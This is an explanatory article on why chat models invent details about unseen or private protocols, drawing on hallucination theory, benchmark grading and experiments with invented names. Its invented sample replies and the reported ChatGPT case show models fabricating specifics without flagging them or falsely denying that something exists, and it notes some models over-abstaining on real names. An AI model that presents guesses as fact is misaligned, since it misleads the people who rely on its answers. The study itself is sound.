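# Why chat models guess about protocols they have not seen in training, and what reduces it

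## What counts as guessing about an unseen protocol

A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers typed questions in ordinary language. People ask these programs about protocols, which are named sets of rules or steps, such as the message format that two machines share, a laboratory or clinical procedure, or a company's routine for handling complaints. Many protocols have never been shared outside the organisation that wrote them. When someone asks about one of those, the reply often contains plausible details that the model has no source for, in the same even tone as a reply about a protocol that thousands of web pages describe. A reader who doesn't know that a port number is a guess may configure a server with it without checking it.

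Researchers have mostly studied this behaviour with made-up names and private software libraries, and very rarely with real unpublished protocols, so conclusions about real protocols come mainly from similar cases.

### Where an answer comes from

A chat model is built on a large language model, which *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes as a neural network that learns from large text collections to generate text by predicting what comes next. Developers train the network on those collections, then train it further to shape its behaviour. After that the model is frozen, as *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) puts it. An answer can therefore draw on the patterns that training left in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and on the context, which is all the text in front of the model at that moment: the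 question, earlier messages, any document the user has pasted in, and any search results that the surrounding software has fetched, a step engineers call retrieval.

The patterns are not labelled with their sources, and nobody can trace a reply back to particular training sources. A pattern can also supply the form of an answer without the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give Adam Kalai's birthday as day and month, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each answer had the right format because the model had learned how birthdays are written, but it had not learned Kalai's birthday.

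Training data also has a cutoff, which the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) defines as the date after which a model has no new training data to inform its answers. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff for a given resource, and documents large gaps between the two, partly because newer web crawls contain older material. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) put 1,713 questions about news events to a range of models and looked for dates at which the answers abruptly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, they list a declared cutoff of July 2024, but the measured drop came in September 2023 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. So even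 a user who knows when a protocol came out cannot tell from the declared cutoff whether it was in the model's training data.

### Four cases that look alike

An unseen protocol is one whose content was not in the training data and is not in the conversation. It may be private, though leaks and code samples in public repositories can put fragments of a private protocol into the training data. It may be public but too recent to be in the training data, or so rare that the data contains little, if anything, about it. Or it may not exist, because the user misremembered a name or copied one that another chatbot made up.

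In each case, the question supplies the protocol's name, and the model has learned little or nothing about it in training. The model can draw only on the words in the name and on what similar protocols are usually like. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) offers some evidence that models respond to this lack of information rather than to whether the thing named exists. It compares how often models abstained (declined to answer or expressed doubt) on invented names, rare real names (at most 15 occurrences in a web-scale corpus) and common real names (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare names, but at only 0.322 with abstention on common ones. The correlation does not show that the rates are equal. The comparison also had no category for private protocols, so extending the result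 to them is an inference. It is a fair one, because a private protocol that is missing from the training text gives the model no more to learn from than an invented one.

Checking sources outside the model can distinguish these cases. A web search can find the recent protocol and usually the rare one, but not the private or non-existent one. Only a person with access to the company's files can tell those last two apart.

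### Six replies to one question

Orrinfeld, a fictitious logistics firm, has written the Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol, which temperature sensors in its warehouses use to report to a server. The firm has never shared the specification with anyone outside. A new technician asks a chat model for the protocol's message fields, its error codes and its port (the number that identifies which program on a computer should receive incoming traffic). The model has no web search, and the technician attaches no files. The table lists six invented replies.

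| Kind of reply | What the technician reads | Claims without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | "The protocol sends JSON messages to port 8883. The fields are device_id, timestamp, temperature and battery. Error 401 means failed authentication; 503 means the server is unavailable." | Every detail, none marked |
| Hedged compliance | "I can't confirm that this protocol exists. It sends JSON messages to port 8883, with the fields device_id, timestamp, temperature and battery, and the error codes 401 and 503." | The same details; the doubt covers existence only |
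| Flagged guess | "I have no source for this protocol. Port 8883 is a guess from similar systems. So are JSON and the fields device_id, timestamp, temperature and battery. Codes 401 and 503 are a weaker guess, from web servers." | The same details, each marked as a guess |
| Abstention | "I don't know this protocol's fields, port or error codes." | None |
| Request for the document | "I don't have the specification. If you paste it, or a sample message, I can work from that." | None |
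| Denial | "There is no Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol. You are probably thinking of MQTT." | That the protocol does not exist, and that the technician is confused |

The fabricated details sound plausible because each resembles something in public text. Port 8883 is the usual port for encrypted traffic in MQTT, a public protocol that many sensor systems use. The codes 401 and 503 come from HTTP, the protocol of the web. Each of these details is an unflagged guess, meaning that the model has no source for it and the reply presents it as fact.

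The names for the first two rows come from *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), which tested 17 models with requests for code that nobody could properly write, including code for fictional protocols. Confident fabrication, about two thirds of the ungrounded replies, is complete code with no caveat. Hedged compliance, about a fifth, is a warning that the thing may not exist, followed by the invented code anyway. The labels are hard to apply consistently. A human and an automated judge both classed 42 replies as hallucinations, but agreed on the kind of behaviour in only 67% of them.

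Hedged compliance is poor caution here because it casts doubt on whether the protocol exists instead of on the details. The technician knows the protocol exists, since the sensors on the wall use it, so they can dismiss the warning and are left with the same bare details as in the confident version. The flagged guess contains those details too, but the technician can see what each one is based on and might reasonably try port 8883 first. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes an appropriately hedged error as a hypothesis that the reader can consider.

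Abstaining is safe but leaves the technician where they started. Asking for the document is more useful, provided that one exists and the technician may share it. Either response can still contain a guess. For example, "Are you on version 2 or version 3?" assumes that the protocol has versions. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented claims about related matters in about one in six. Even with the document, the model can make up details that it omits, such as error codes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) has a test category for inventing a value that a supplied document does not contain.

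Studies draw these boundaries differently. Jung and Gonen count a reply as abstention if it asks for context, suggests that the user made a typing error, or breaks down an unfamiliar name to make a reasonable guess. Abstention rates from their benchmark can therefore include what the table calls flagged guesses.

### Denial as a guess

The flat denial is also an unflagged guess, although it looks like the most careful reply in the table because it gives no port or fields. The model's only evidence was that the name matched little or nothing in its training, which is equally true of protocols that are private, recent, very rare or non-existent. The denial states the last of these possibilities as fact, and in Orrinfeld's case it is false.

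*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia entries written by language models, gives its automated checker three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. The checker may choose "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts the claim, and must choose "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't address it. By that standard, the model could say at most that it has no information on a protocol called Orrinfeld.

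A denial of this kind went wrong in January 2026, when the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, by United States forces hours earlier. ChatGPT's reply began, "That didn't happen." CJR reports that the version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes Wired's account that the reply attributed the supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. A search would not correct the answer given to Orrinfeld's technician, because it would not find the specification.

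Denying that something exists can be the correct reply when there is a public list to check against. Dasu and colleagues rightly count it as correct when a model denies that a software package exists, because the names they planted are not in the public package registries. No such list covers every company's internal protocols. Jung and Gonen treat a name as non-existent if it never occurs in their corpus, and they concede that this may mislabel some real concepts. A model that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would do well on both benchmarks and still be wrong about Orrinfeld, so a high score for denying invented names is weak evidence of how a model handles private ones.

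### Errors, lies and inferences

Suppose the technician pastes in the specification, which gives port 8883, and the model replies with 8838. That is an ordinary error, because the model had the right number and garbled it. Dasu and colleagues propose a test for code that carries over fairly well, which is whether a perfect debugger could repair the output without changing what it is based on. The debugger could correct the port by swapping two digits to match the specification, but it could not repair the fabricated fields, because they have no source to check against. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) draws a related line between wrong answers a model gives when its parameters lack the right one and wrong answers it gives despite having the right one. Only the first kind is possible with a truly private protocol, while both are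 possible with a rare public one.

The term "hallucination" does not follow this distinction. In its broad sense, it means plausible content that is not grounded in training data, context or fact. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the context. By that definition, the garbled port is a hallucination because it contradicts the context, but an outdated answer that matches what the model learned is not. Pęzik and colleagues got an outdated answer when they asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on old American thresholds and expressed no doubt, although the European Union had set that same level as its limit in February 2024. The thresholds had a source, but the model had no basis for implying that they were current, so that implication was an unflagged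 guess.

Calling a fabricated port, such as 8883, a guess avoids the question of whether it is a lie, because the word describes how the detail relates to its sources and leaves out motive. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, follows the usual philosophical definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the hearer to accept as true. A model that has never met the real port has no evident basis for believing that 8883 is wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot determine what a model assesses to be true. The confident tone is harder to judge, because it amounts to a claim to know, and whether that claim is dishonest depends on what the model registers about an unfamiliar name.

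A correct inference, unlike a guess, rests on grounds that settle the detail. If the technician pastes a log line showing that a sensor contacted port 8883 and got back error 7, the model can state both numbers, but not what error 7 means. Even without the log, it is close to certain that the messages identify the sensor somehow, because otherwise the server could not tell one shelf from another. It is less certain that the field is named device_id, and stating that name is closer to guessing. A reply that gives its grounds for each detail at least lets the reader see which ones are less well supported.

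Now suppose that the log never existed and that Orrinfeld's engineers chose 8883. The model's confident fabrication would be right about the port, but it would still be an unflagged guess, because the model would have given the same number if the engineers had chosen 9100. Definitions of hallucination differ on whether this is one. Kalai and colleagues use the word mainly for plausible falsehoods, and Yona and colleagues redefine it as confident error, so a correct port doesn't fit either usage. On the definition of Bang and colleagues, hallucinated content can be true. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* also judges a reply by whether it suits what the model could have known, and not by accuracy alone. For the technician, a lucky guess may even be worse than a wrong one, because a working port makes the incorrect error codes in the same reply look trustworthy.

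One general warning does not fix this, because it doesn't show which details are guesses. Say the technician pastes the log line after all, and the reply gives the port and error number from it but invents four field names and a meaning for error 7. It ends with a note that some details may be inaccurate. The note is true, but it applies equally to the port, which is certain, and the field names, which are invented, so the technician can only check everything or trust everything. More generally, Yona and colleagues point out that a model that hedges every answer equally doesn't help the reader judge any single answer, even if the hedge matches its overall error rate. A note such as "Port 8883 is from your log; the field names are my guess" would be about as long as the warning and would show the technician what to look up.

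## Why training rewards a guess: the statistical theory

Chat models often give guesses without marking them as guesses. Kalai and colleagues trace this to two stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit a model to a huge body of text, producing a base model that continues any text in a likely way. In post-training, they turn the base model into a chat assistant with sample conversations and rewards for good answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal Nature and adds an experiment. It supports the argument about pretraining with theorems, and the argument about post-training with a short calculation and a claim about how developers choose between models, which is much harder to check.

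### From checking statements to generating them

Pretraining text has no labels showing which statements are true. But a base model gives every statement a probability, which can be used as a rough test of whether the statement is true. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate of this test sets a lower limit on how often the model generates errors.

They start with a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. They assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors at all. Then they set a quiz, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are valid statements, as frequent as in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. The model "answers" through a cut-off: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and as invalid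 otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of the quiz that comes out wrong, and err for the probability that the model generates an error. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution. It is a weak measure of calibration.

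The factor of 2 arises because the quiz contains any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), while the cut-off is 1/|E|. The model therefore generates any error above the cut-off more than twice as often as the quiz contains it. The cut-off can also misclassify valid statements, when the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model still gives the statements below the cut-off the right total probability. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

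One person's birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. Of 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. If the birthday is missing from the training text, a model with no other clue gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so every date counts as invalid. This is correct for all the wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%.

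Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model that has learned them does well on the quiz, so err_iiv is close to zero and the inequality sets no minimum. This fits what users see, since chat models rarely misspell words but do invent dates.

### Facts seen once and facts never seen

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this result for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can settle. Arithmetic settles whether 572 is less than 120,523. Only a record of the lunch can settle who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. The 2025 paper extends the result to cover questions put to the model and training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

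err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that those examples answer exactly once, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question c, and the formula uses the smallest |E_c| of any question. The third term matters when the collection is small. With 10,000 examples it is 0.9, which cancels almost all of the bound, but with a billion it is 0.005. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

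The proof shows that the unavoidable errors fall on facts missing from the training data, not on facts that appeared in it once. The singleton rate comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. A birdwatcher who has recorded many species only once, for example, should expect to see more new species tomorrow. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training data indicate how many facts the data missed. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) constructs a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, even once. This model makes errors only on unseen facts, and its error rate is close to the minimum.

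The central step of the proof is that when a fact never appeared in training, the training data does not depend on the answer, so the answer might as well have been chosen after training ended. If Orrinfeld's engineers decided what error 7 means the day after the model was frozen, nothing in the earlier text could make the model's reply depend on their decision. The supplement's calibrated model abstains on such a question as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks among the possible answers with equal probability. Real text contains little abstention to imitate. Kalai and Vempala remark that a sentence that begins with a claim seldom ends with the writer admitting they have no idea.

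The rate in the theorem does not carry over to private protocols. It is an average weighted by how often each question occurs in the training distribution, and questions about Orrinfeld almost never appear in public text. A base model could get every Orrinfeld question wrong, or abstain on all of them, without visibly changing that average. The argument about the engineers still applies, since it needs only that the specification left no trace in the training text. It implies that the model's answers cannot depend on what the specification says, but we cannot infer from it how often the model will answer. Kalai and Vempala prove their bound for a model that generates text without a prompt, and they expect more hallucination when prompts differ from the training data. Their example is a request to name the 15 elves of San Salami, which has no factual completion.

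Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on how hallucination relates to calibration and to facts seen only once in training. They trained bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the second rise to be only half as large as the first because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns report that the exact coefficients varied considerably between kinds of model, so they treat the bound as a guide rather than a formula for predicting error rates. Their listed reviewers are A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, so the paper is not quite an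 outside check on the theory.

The theory also does not cover every invented fact. Publishers and writers mention a book or article in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet chat models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model may therefore garble a rare public protocol even if its training data described it several times.

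### Why a model can still say "I don't know"

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors of this kind. It still satisfies the inequality, because it puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in real text, which brings δ close to 1 and removes the lower bound on errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to anything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and that even this depends on calibration.

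*Innovation* (2026) strengthens the result under the same condition. If a model is calibrated and its training data missed any facts, the model must assign some probability to statements outside the data. With high probability, a fixed fraction of that assigned probability falls on false statements.

There is a good argument that base models meet the condition. Pretraining minimises a standard measure of how badly the model predicts text. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would lower that measure, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. This assumes that the model can make such an adjustment. For direct evidence, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. But the charts come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala caution that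 their theorem concerns calibration over the facts in generated text, which is a different property.

Post-training can therefore trade some skill at predicting text for fewer false statements. Abstaining on the right questions is difficult because models distinguish only imperfectly between questions they can answer correctly and those they can't. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues point out that ignorance can be easier to handle than partial knowledge. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. A private protocol can resemble the harder case because its name often consists of familiar words. The model has also learned a lot about sensors and protocols in general, even if it has learned nothing about Orrinfeld's.

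### Completion by convention

Birthdays suit the theorem because one date is about as likely as another. Protocols are less arbitrary, since engineers borrow from each other. A sensor that sends encrypted MQTT messages is much more likely to use port 8883 than port 41207, and most sensor readings come with a timestamp. A base model learns these conventions the same way it learns spelling. When a question names a protocol that was not in its training data, the model fills each gap with what similar protocols usually do. These guesses are better than chance where the designers followed convention but wrong where they didn't, so the reply mixes right and wrong details in the same tone.

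Abbreviations provide a small example of this pattern. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy", both of which have the right initials. Claude's answer was an investment fund whose initials did not match, described as trading on the New York Stock Exchange. In the bigram models of Miao and Kearns, every neighbouring pair in a generated record came from a real record, but the whole record could still be false, giving a film a director, genre and year that did not belong together.

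Suppose a reply about Orrinfeld's protocol contains eight details, each 60% likely to be right. On average, 4.8 of them will be right. If the details are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. Under the same assumption, a technician who checks two has a 36% chance of finding both correct, but that would not make the other six any more likely to be right.

Real details are rarely independent. If Orrinfeld copied all of MQTT's defaults, the guesses for the port and the message format are probably both right, and if it designed everything from scratch, they are probably both wrong. In the extreme case, where all eight details are either right together or wrong together, the chance of a fully correct reply rises to 60%. The 60% is only an illustration, and the true figure will vary from detail to detail. A guess that there is a timestamp field is likely to be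 right, while a meaning for error 7 is close to a blind guess.

The theory in its basic form does not distinguish partly false replies from wholly false ones. Kalai and colleagues count a reply as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers. A reply with seven correct details and one invented error code therefore counts the same as one with eight invented details.

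### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training often includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on questions paired with good answers. People or programs write these answers, which may include facts the base model hasn't learned. Researchers had long suspected that examples containing such facts teach a model to make claims it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took questions built from the Wikidata database and asked the base model each one many times, varying the examples in the prompt. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. Its wrong answers were usually still the right kind of answer. For example, when asked where Benedict is, it variously answered Louisiana,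 New Mexico, Washington and Texas, while the correct answer is Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size that contained different proportions of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had absorbed few of them, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had absorbed all of them and did worse on other questions. A regression across the runs gives the size of the effect:

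accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

Accuracy also fell on the facts best known to the model before fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning set consisted only of unknown facts, accuracy on test questions about these best-known facts was 95.6% after early stopping but 55.8% after full training.

Gekhman and colleagues measured hallucination by test accuracy, so their result is about losing existing knowledge. It offers little evidence about how a model responds to a name that was not in its training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) is more relevant. It reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the answers that accompanied unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If those answers were specific and confident, the model's answers are too,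 but developers can shift its replies toward "I don't know" by relabeling the examples that way. On this account, the model's reply about Orrinfeld depends partly on how developers trained it to respond to other unfamiliar questions. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants more abstention, although the experiments used unfamiliar questions in general, not private protocols.

Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced several times, and later work has looked more closely at the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, and it separates kinds of knowledge that earlier studies had mixed. Miao and Kearns cut hallucination by up to 40% by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. In fine-tuned language models, the reduction was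 statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The repetition deliberately makes the model overconfident about facts it has learned well, which leaves less probability for invented ones. This result challenges the usual practice of removing duplicates from training data, but repetition cannot supply a protocol specification that the data never contained.

### How grading favours a guess

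Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is 30% confident in its best answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, while saying "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average at 1% confidence. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under right-or-wrong grading, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct. Even the eight-detail reply about Orrinfeld, which has a 1.7% chance of being entirely right, scores better on average than abstaining.

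To remove this advantage, they propose that graders choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The guess at 30% confidence now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score of a guess is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for abstaining. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the deduction at this threshold as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds. The Nature version gives the correct figure, 3.

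The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The scores in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per question, no deduction | Score per question, 3-point deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
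| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −2.01 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.56 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When wrong answers lose points, it falls far behind. A program that never answers then beats both models, which shows how often they answered below the 75% threshold.

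Right-or-wrong grading is common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so even on WildBench a made-up specification could score higher than "I don't know".

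### Does changed grading change behaviour?

The calculation shows what a model should do to maximise its score. The evidence that benchmark scores actually made today's chat models guess is thinner. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In the proposed explanation, developers choose data, designs and training methods that raise the headline scores, and those choices favour models that guess.

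In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested one step in this argument. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This filter reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also lowered accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, while its score with one point deducted for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A team would therefore have reason to reject the filter if it looked only at accuracy, but to adopt it if it counted errors. The experiment shows that this incentive exists, but not that any team has acted on it.

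The same experiments show that a scoring rule written into the question can change a model's reply. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions in the ordinary test, but to only 1.5% when the prompt said that only fully correct answers would earn credit. The model was the same in both runs, so this is evidence about instructions, not training. Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under the new scoring, so their results don't show whether a retrained model would abstain without being told the rule. Stated rules also have a limited effect. When the prompt specified deductions of 3 or 9 points, all four leading models still scored below zero without the filter.

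GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions, even though most leading benchmarks at the time still gave no credit for declining. Its accuracy was only two points lower than that of the older o4-mini. Developers can evidently reduce guessing before the benchmarks change, so grading seems to put steady pressure on them without fully explaining what their models do.

Better scoring alone would not solve the problem of private protocols, because a benchmark needs an answer key and no public benchmark can include one for Orrinfeld's specification. Developers could reward abstention on invented names, or penalise errors about obscure public facts, and hope that models also learn to abstain on private protocols. Jung and Gonen found that abstention on rare names correlates with abstention on invented names, which is a modest reason for that hope.

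## Experiments with names that do not exist

A test that uses invented names needs no answer key, because any specific detail a model gives about something that does not exist is ungrounded. Jung and Gonen asked 21 models about invented terms and events. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models for code that relied on invented software packages or other impossibilities. Models guessed often in both experiments, and the rate depended heavily on the wording of the request.

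### How PhantomBench invents its names

Jung and Gonen invented names based on 17 collections of real ones from medicine, science, law, public events and creative works. They altered terms, such as "nuclear chemistry", by replacing half of the words. Some of the replacements were new words. For example, they combined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make the term "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, meaning particular events, works or places, they joined a common phrase to a rarer one from the same category. For example, they joined "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" to name a made-up conference, Methods in Intelligent Human.

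They then searched Dolma for each name in four styles of capitalisation and threw out any that appeared, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. Dolma is a public collection of web pages, academic papers, code and books with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the remaining names could pass for real, such as the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, while others are odd, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships". Two people rated a sample and found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, but the invented entities less specific, at 2.6 out of 5 against 3.6 for the real ones.

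The basic questions cover whether the named thing exists, what it means, when it arose or took place, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as judge and classifies each reply as an abstention or not. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that are not abstentions. The judge counts a guess with enough caveats as an abstention, so the rate is closer to the share of replies that guess without enough caveats. To check the judge, four people labelled 120 replies, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

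### Questions that assume the thing exists

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about every name in the benchmark. Some questions asked whether a term exists ("Is entermolecule chemistry a real term?"), while others assumed that it does ("What does entermolecule chemistry mean?"). On average, the models hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of the questions about meaning. Hallucination rates varied even more between models, from 7.3% overall for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Asked where the made-up "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave a second name for the disaster.

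Jung and Gonen tested other models on samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table shows some of the resulting hallucination rates, in per cent.

| Model and type of name | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, terms | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, terms | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, terms | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
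| Gemini 2.5 Pro, terms | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, entities | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, shows the effect of presupposition most clearly. When asked whether an invented term existed, it wrongly said yes about 4% of the time. When asked where the term came from, it answered as if the term were real almost three-quarters of the time. The model could evidently reject unfamiliar names, but most questions did not prompt it to do so. Some researchers therefore propose asking first whether a term exists.

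Presupposition cannot be the whole explanation. A question about a date also presupposes existence, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less on dates than on existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when asked open questions, such as what a term is used for, than when asked for dates and places, because many more answers sound acceptable. If that is right, "How does the Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol work?" should lead to more guessing than "Which port does it use?". A model could use the name alone to write a fluent paragraph about sensors reporting to a server, and no sentence in it would look wrong.

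Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest closed model in the experiment, did no better on invented entities when asked directly whether they existed, and accepted more than a quarter of them. The judge is from the same model family and may share some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's blind spots, so these figures deserve a little more caution than the others.

A low rate can also come from a general reluctance to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented names, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on common real names. Such a model is safer for someone at Orrinfeld to ask about the sensor protocol, but it is less useful for MQTT because it may decline questions it could have answered.

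Some abstentions also contain false claims about related matters. When asked about the same Delta Air train crash, Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but then described a derailment near the airport in Atlanta that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Because the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, it cannot record such a reply as a partial failure.

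Training models for medicine or law did not consistently reduce hallucination about unfamiliar terms from those fields. MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But two other specialised models hallucinated more than their general counterparts: BioMistral, a medical model, at 76.0% compared with 66.8%, and SaulLM, a legal model, at 89.7% compared with 63.8%. Specialised training therefore does not ensure that a model will say when a clinic's own procedure is unfamiliar to it.

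### Requests for code that nobody can write

People who work with a protocol often want a program that uses it rather than a description of it. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 programming requests that no one can satisfy. Some require something impossible, such as an algorithm faster than a proven limit. Others rely on a package, compiler option or protocol that does not exist. Another 91 requests serve as controls, on which a model that refused everything would do badly. Each control changes an impossible request just enough to make it possible, for example by replacing the invented package rand_constant_time with the real package subtle.

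All 17 models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download them, and they range from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. On the impossible requests, 54% of replies were ungrounded code and 31% were refusals. The other 15% were grounded but were not refusals, as when a model corrected a misspelled package name without saying so. On the controls, only one reply in 1,547 was a wrongful refusal. These models could therefore have refused much more often before wrongful refusals became a nuisance, unlike the more reluctant models in PhantomBench.

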